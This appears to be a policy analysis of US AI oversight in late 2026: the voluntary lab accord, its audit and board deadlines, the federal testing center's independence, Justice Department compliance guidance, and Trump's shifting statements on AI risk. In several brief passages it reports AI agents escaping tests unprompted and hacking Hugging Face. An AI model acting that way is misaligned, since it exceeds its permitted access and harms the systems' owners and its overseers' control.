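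CAISSI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models, was also moving closer to the White House. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, the Associated Press reported on November 8, based on its own sources. PBS News ran the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), and the AP's headline referred to concerns about the center's independence.

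Formally, the center's staff answer to the head of NIST, who was also their acting director, and through him to the commerce secretary. An informal line to the White House gives them a second boss without changing that chain. It also leaves fewer records, so if the White House asked the center to delay a test or soften a finding, there might be no written order for Congress to request later.

The AP calls the center an independent division of Commerce, but that independence has always depended on practice. Unlike the FTC, the center has no commissioners with fixed terms, and a president is entitled to know what his own agencies have found. The center's results are useful only if companies and the public believe that its evaluators report what they see. Labs submit their models voluntarily, so a lab that had quarreled with the White House might reasonably hesitate to give a political office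 an early look at its next product. Its competitors might worry that a favored company would get an easier test.

One possible innocent explanation is that the White House realized it needed the people who know most about testing models. The June order on AI and cybersecurity had given the center no role, and the Commerce Department declined to explain why when Axios' *AI+ Government* asked. Clayton's task force had also started without anyone from Commerce on its published lists.

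The government needs its own evaluators to tell justified warnings from promotion. One person whom Axios interviewed in June pointed out that the labs have good reasons to raise the alarm about their models but also "have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities".

A closer relationship could therefore make the center more influential but less trusted. Publishing its test methods and a version of its results would help with trust, because outsiders could check whether the conclusions followed from the tests. But the center had stopped publishing its safety reports by August.

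### The working group on the accord

In October the task force set up a working group, led by Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, that is responsible for putting the accord into practice. Congress created Cairncross's post in 2021 to advise the president on cybersecurity and coordinate the agencies that work on it. He is a reasonable choice because the summer's worst incidents were break-ins, but neither his office nor Clayton's regulates AI companies. Ferguson, the task force leader with the most power over the labs, leads a different committee.

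The first visible progress on the accord came on December 3, when task force members met SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists Ferguson, Michael and Kupor among the attendees, as well as Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who was not on the October lists. Stan does not list Cairncross, though he may have attended.

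Ashley Gold of Semafor reported the deadlines that day, citing an administration official. The White House confirmed them that evening on its Rapid Response 47 account on X.

The participants also discussed recent AI discoveries in cryptography, which protects data such as bank transfers and private messages. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) described the technology industry as reeling from an unspecified breakthrough that might threaten older encryption. According to the White House, the task force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This wording does not rule out a slower threat or one limited to a few systems.

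The episode also exposed a gap in the plan for incident reports. In October, the White House told Michael to cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". The first three don't include a lab's discovery of a way to break encryption, which the government would want to know about at once. Michael's protocol should explicitly mention dangerous discoveries.

### Five commitments, two dates

Semafor described the result as deadlines for "four central goals" of the accord, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). These appear to match the accord's four layers. There are five commitments because the controls have two dates:

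| Part of the accord | What each company agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| External audit | Hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 |
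| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The controls should check the "alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Faisal (2026) complains in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the critical areas. They are probably cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which the accord names. However, The News International mentions December roadmaps only for cybersecurity and biosecurity, so it is unclear when the companies will address chemical threats.

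The commitments also differ in strength. The White House wrote that the companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to having minimum standards, but that they "will aim" to hold the board meetings. Faisal applies the weaker wording to all the measures, although in the passages Reuters quotes it covers only the board meetings. The wording may just reflect how hard it is to get directors together in January, but it gives a company that misses the date an excuse.

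### What a date adds to a voluntary promise

Until December 3, a company that had done nothing about the accord could honestly claim to be working on it. After December 31, it will either have an auditor or not. Safety staff who want money for an audit can now cite that deadline, and because all six companies share it, none has to pay for an audit while its rivals wait.

But the deadlines mostly cover the start of the work. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will set the timelines in their roadmaps themselves, and Faisal notes that there is no common date by which the controls must be fully working.

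The order of the deadlines is also awkward. An auditor hired on December 31 would start a month before the company must have minimum standards to check against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, when the auditor will have been working for a month at most. The first board meetings will probably cover plans and hiring, with little evidence on whether the controls work. A committee could use such a meeting to decide what the auditor may see and when it wants a first report.

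"Minimum internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six auditors could give favorable opinions based on different standards. One lab might require a second person to approve any test with internet access, while another might require only a log. The companies agreed in the accord to develop standards together, which could solve this, but the December dates do not depend on those joint standards.

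### Who could do the audits

None of the accounts of the December meeting explains who qualifies as an auditor. A company might hire a large accounting firm, which knows how to check whether people followed a procedure but has much less experience with frontier models. Or it might choose a specialist such as METR, which has already evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR could find dangerous behavior that an accountant would miss, but a small research group may struggle to examine a whole company's controls. A good audit would probably need both kinds of expertise, and there are few groups like METR for six companies to hire in four weeks.

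Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended. The White House now says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which taken literally would mean testing the models too. This could be loose drafting, but the working group should clarify it, because the broader job takes more access and money, and a company that wants a cheap audit will read the phrase narrowly.

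Some companies may already meet part of the commitments. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, so it could satisfy the January goal by putting the accord on that committee's agenda. SpaceX may have more to do, since its directors mainly oversaw a rocket and satellite company until it took over xAI. Nvidia mostly sells chips, but it also releases its own Nemotron models, which its auditor could examine.

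### Who will check

The companies' own board committees are the only bodies with a stated duty to review compliance. Clayton and Cairncross's working group can ask the companies about their progress, but it has published no criteria for judging the answers and has no right to see an audit.

The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Faisal, who credits Semafor with breaking the story. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023 as an industry group to work on safety. Using a single channel saves time and could help the companies agree on common standards. But officials could end up hearing a position that all the members accept, when the most useful information might be that one lab is well behind the others. The working group would do better to use the Forum for standards and ask each company separately about its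 own progress. Ferguson has reason to want this too, since in September he was suspicious of AI companies that sought permission to coordinate.

The companies have to announce their roadmaps, so outsiders will notice if one is missing. But the companies do not have to name their auditors or publish any findings. A company could easily name its auditor, which would let others judge whether the firm was competent and independent. Publishing full audit reports is riskier because they could describe weaknesses that hackers might use, but a short public opinion from the auditor, like the one in a company's annual accounts, would avoid most of that risk.

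Congress may judge the companies most strictly. Democrats won the November elections and take control in January, and committee chairs can subpoena documents or call executives to testify. A senator could ask each chief executive to say under oath whom the company hired, when, and what the auditor found.

The dates also suit the task force's schedule. Its report is probably due 12 days after the second deadline, on February 12. By then the task force will know whether the companies kept their first dated promises, which is relevant to whether voluntary commitments are enough, but it will know little about whether the controls work.

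### What happens if a company misses a deadline

No account of the December meeting mentions a penalty. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the September accord as keeping the United States on a "self-regulatory framework", and the dates do not change that. Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" is fair if "heft" means political weight.

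The administration's record does not suggest that it will be strict. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the administration had missed deadlines in Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, including the Commerce Department's. The FTC published a draft of its policy statement almost four months after the final version was due. When asked about the delays, the White House replied that Trump was making sure America led the world in AI. Companies that see federal agencies miss deadlines in a signed order may conclude that they can do the same with a voluntary agreement.

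The government has some leverage outside the accord, including its contracts. A June 6 national security memorandum lets it end contracts with technology suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A single late auditor would hardly count as a pattern, and ending a contract would deprive the government of a model it uses. The threat might work on a company that ignored the accord for a year.

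For now, the most likely consequence is embarrassment. The risk of it should be enough to get auditors hired, because hiring one is cheap and not hiring one would make headlines, but it is a much weaker reason to give them full access.

### The guidance for prosecutors

On the same day as the meeting, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on how to judge the compliance programs of companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI. A compliance program is a company's system for preventing and catching lawbreaking by its own people. The guidance, issued in coordination with the department's new unit, may matter more than the deadlines.

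A company can be criminally liable for what an employee does on the job if the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors have a lot of discretion over whether to charge the company, how large a fine to seek, and whether to insist on an outside monitor, and they consider the quality of its compliance program when making these decisions. They generally ask whether the program was well designed, whether it had enough resources and authority, and whether it worked in practice. The Justice Department had already added questions about AI risks in 2024.

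Weiss said the department hopes companies will "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". If, for example, an engineer used a lab's agent to copy files from a competitor's servers, prosecutors would want to know whether the lab had limited which systems the agent could reach, whether anyone was monitoring it, and whether outsiders had tested those limits. A lab that had taken these precautions would have a better chance of seeing only the engineer charged.

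This gives companies a selfish reason to do much of what the accord asks. It also applies to Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, and to ordinary businesses, such as a bank that lets an AI agent move customers' money. Woodward presented it as a way to make prosecutors' decisions more predictable and so encourage companies to adopt AI safely.

Unlike Clayton's task force, the department can also offer companies leniency from prosecution in return for candor. Under a policy its Criminal Division revised in May 2025, a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage will usually avoid prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances. The policy covers only criminal charges.

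The guidance applies only once prosecutors are investigating a possible crime, and having no controls is not itself a crime. Most of the incidents that led to the accord, in which agents escaped from tests without anyone telling them to, might never lead to such an investigation. For those incidents, the federal government still relies mostly on the companies' December 3 promises.

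## Did the administration move toward treating AI as a risk?

The administration moved toward treating AI as a risk, mostly in the bodies it set up and somewhat in how it talked. Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and less than three months later, on December 3, members of the task force were agreeing on dates for AI companies to hire outside auditors. But the administration put no new safety duties on AI companies, and Trump does not appear to have endorsed a bill that would.

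### What Trump said, and where

On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. By the next day, Trump had rejected the idea but said that guardrails could be added, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*.

Trump was much harsher on Monday. In a series of Truth Social posts, he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026), an Associated Press story, presents the posts as a reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had asked for more government oversight.

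The same day, Huang took a call from Trump during a live interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026).

Trump's denial that AI would take over the world did not rule out other dangers. In the same posts, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Even at his most dismissive, he accepted that an AI company could do something the government should stop.

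Trump sounded more open to guardrails on CBS's 60 Minutes on November 8, five days after the midterm elections. Asked whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he said the dangers were manageable and added, "I don't mind guardrails." Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards. But he did not want rules to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He wrongly claimed that China had no such restrictions. China does regulate its AI companies, though mostly over political content.

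On November 19, Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Two news agencies quote his next remark differently. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust".

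The difference matters because opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strong American laws, while "globalist" regulation means international rules, which Trump had repeatedly rejected. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also uses "robust" and credits White House pool reports, notes that one reporter shares with the rest of the press. Bloomberg may have used the same notes, so the two stories may not be independent.

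AFP's version fits a speech to foreign leaders, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also treated the remark as being about global rules. In both versions, Trump opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", which could include domestic laws, but the speech is still weaker evidence about American legislation than Bloomberg's wording suggests.

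These statements went back and forth rather than moving steadily from denial to concern. In July, Trump had said he was weighing AI controls, and he mentioned guardrails just before the hoax posts. By November he was roughly back where he had started, saying that AI has some dangers but they are manageable, and that rules must not slow America down. The hoax posts look more like an outburst at Amodei and other critics than a settled policy.

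### Vance, Sacks and Clayton

Vance's remarks fit that position. On the day of the accord, he praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Sacks's views were closer to the hoax posts. He blamed the alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, according to Basu. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. A month later, the task force put him in charge of its study of AI risk. That choice suggests the administration had not come to see AI as a serious danger.

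Clayton had already called AI a threat in July, two months before Trump called the fears a hoax. He was thinking mainly of foreign adversaries. But in October, his task force also warned American labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", in a statement that Stan quotes.

### The case that policy changed

Reuters saw "some openness to safeguards" in the president's November interview, though he had preferred to let technology companies police themselves. His officials' actions are better evidence. Curi writes that the task force brought together the administration's scattered AI work. She also reports that the government had already conducted voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

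The FTC then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Justice Department told prosecutors how to evaluate companies' controls on their AI. Officials who thought the dangers were imaginary would have had little reason to do this. Ferguson is a good example of the change. He wrote the Rytr dissent, but by September 2026 he was holding AI companies responsible for what their agents did.

However, much of this began before the hoax posts. The Commerce Department signed its latest testing agreements in May, Trump ordered the classified hacking tests in June, and the FTC opened its investigation in the summer. The Arms Control Association titled its article on a June memorandum "U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance". If policy did shift, the shift probably began by June, and the task force continued it more than caused it.

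### The case that it did not

Basu makes a good case that the administration's approach did not change. He writes that the accord "formalizes industry self-regulation as Washington's response" to the most alarming series of AI safety failures yet. In his earlier article, he calls Trump an "accelerationist from the start". On this view, the administration answered demands for rules by asking companies to promise to do what many of them were already doing.

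Some Republicans wanted more than that. At a hearing on September 30, the day after the accord, Senator Josh Hawley called for new AI regulations and promoted a coming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

A more cynical theory is that the task force exists to prevent binding rules. Khan's description of self-regulation as "a proven failure" fits this theory, though she was criticizing the accord, not the task force. Kupor gives the theory some support by arguing for audits and reports to company boards in place of rigid laws. The task force could also prevent binding rules without its members intending it, because a senator who dislikes a bill requiring audits can say that the companies have already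 promised them.

Congress was already struggling to agree on AI legislation before Trump announced the task force. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published two weeks later, the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. The accord also leaves room for future laws. The task force may still delay a safety law, but there is little evidence that it has stopped one, and no direct evidence that Trump created it for that purpose.

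### What had changed by December 2026

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a change. An official can create a committee without requiring anything of a company, so it makes sense to look at each kind of change separately.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tone | Trump had gone from "hoax" to "bad elements" that need careful management, but he still opposed anything that would "stifle" AI |
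| Institutions | The White House had a task force with a charter, PCAST had a risk study to write, and the Justice Department had a unit for crimes involving AI |
| Duties on companies | No new federal safety duties; the accord and its deadlines were voluntary |
| Money and staff | No known new funding for the task force or the Commerce Department's testing center |
| Congress and state laws | Trump had said he was open to working with Democrats, but his order against state AI laws was still in place |

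Institutions changed the most, but those changes may not last. The task force might dissolve after its 120 days. It was set up to report to Trump and Wiles, his chief of staff, who had encouraged some oversight of AI. An hour after the 60 Minutes interview, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace her, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). Miller is best known for his work on immigration, and it is unclear how he would treat a recommendation to regulate AI companies.

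The December deadlines made the accord more specific but no more enforceable. Political Wire quotes Semafor as still calling it "nonbinding". The clearest new legal requirement of the autumn was a chip licensing rule that the Commerce Department issued in November, covering data center operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Business Standard describes it as an attempt to keep China from using advanced American chips offshore. The rule treats AI as dangerous in an adversary's hands but does not require American labs to make their models safer.

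A large budget increase for the Commerce Department's very small testing center would be better evidence of a shift toward treating AI as a risk than another speech, because spending more on one thing usually means spending less on another. Only Congress can appropriate the money, but Trump can ask for it. His next budget request is due by February 1, 2027, 11 days before the task force's likely deadline, though presidents often send theirs late.

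### Congress and the states

Some Republicans in Congress were open to AI rules before Trump was. On September 14, the day of the hoax posts, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". Trump saw no role for Congress, according to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026). The next day, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

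Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. A binding safety law therefore needs either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

The task force's report could matter most in Congress. If it recommends a law, Republicans could vote for one without defying Trump, but if it concludes that existing powers are enough, they can cite it as a reason to vote no.

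State laws are likely to be part of any deal. The draft that senators negotiated in September combined federal safety rules with an override of state AI laws, which the administration has wanted since 2025. Democrats, who will now set the agenda, will probably demand stricter federal rules in return for the override.

The task force does not appear to have taken a public position on state laws since October, but the administration may have to decide whether to challenge two of them before the report is due. New York's and Illinois's laws on reporting AI incidents take effect in January 2027, and the Justice Department already has a unit for suing over state AI laws. If the department tried to block these two, the administration would be trying to remove legal duties from frontier labs while its own reporting plan remained voluntary. Leaving them alone, at least until Congress passed something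 similar, would be a quiet change from its approach to Colorado.

### What might have caused a shift

The incidents are the best-supported cause, because the responses closely match the problems that came before them. Trump said he was weighing controls after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The accord includes a commitment to stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways, and the task force demanded prompt reports the same day Anthropic told it about the visa applications. But Trump wrote the hoax posts two months after the Hugging Face hack, so the incidents had not settled his view.

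The evidence that resignations influenced the administration is much weaker. Coxon's departure from Anthropic drew public attention to the danger of extinction, which may have added to the pressure on the White House. But no official seems to have cited it as a reason for the accord or the task force, and Trump mocked such warnings that month.

Public opinion probably mattered more. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump hosted the accord's signing nine days after the poll ended. Kupor's remark to Curi in October about taking Americans' anxieties seriously is fairly direct evidence that officials had public opinion in mind.

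The poll does not show that opinion had recently changed, though. In a Gallup survey from April and May 2025, 80% of American adults already wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Despite this support, the administration spent the rest of that year trying to remove rules. The difference in 2026 was probably that the incidents had made the issue more urgent and an election was close.

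The election results cannot explain the accord or the task force, which both came more than a month earlier, though fear of losing might. The results more plausibly explain Trump's guardrails remark. Republicans had lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, according to CBS News. In the interview where he made that remark, Trump also admitted to "bad messaging" on the economy and said his immigration crackdown had been "too tough" at times. His openness to AI safeguards may have been part of a broader effort to sound more moderate after the defeat. It will be clearer whether he meant it once Democrats send him a bill.

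Rivalry with China mostly explains why the change was so limited. Trump cited it when discussing AI controls in July, when attacking the industry's critics in September, and again on 60 Minutes. The rivalry gives the administration a reason to restrict chip exports but also to avoid restricting American labs. Even the November chip rule is poor evidence of new concern about AI safety. The Commerce Department issued it amid an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, which had strengthened calls in Congress for tighter export controls.
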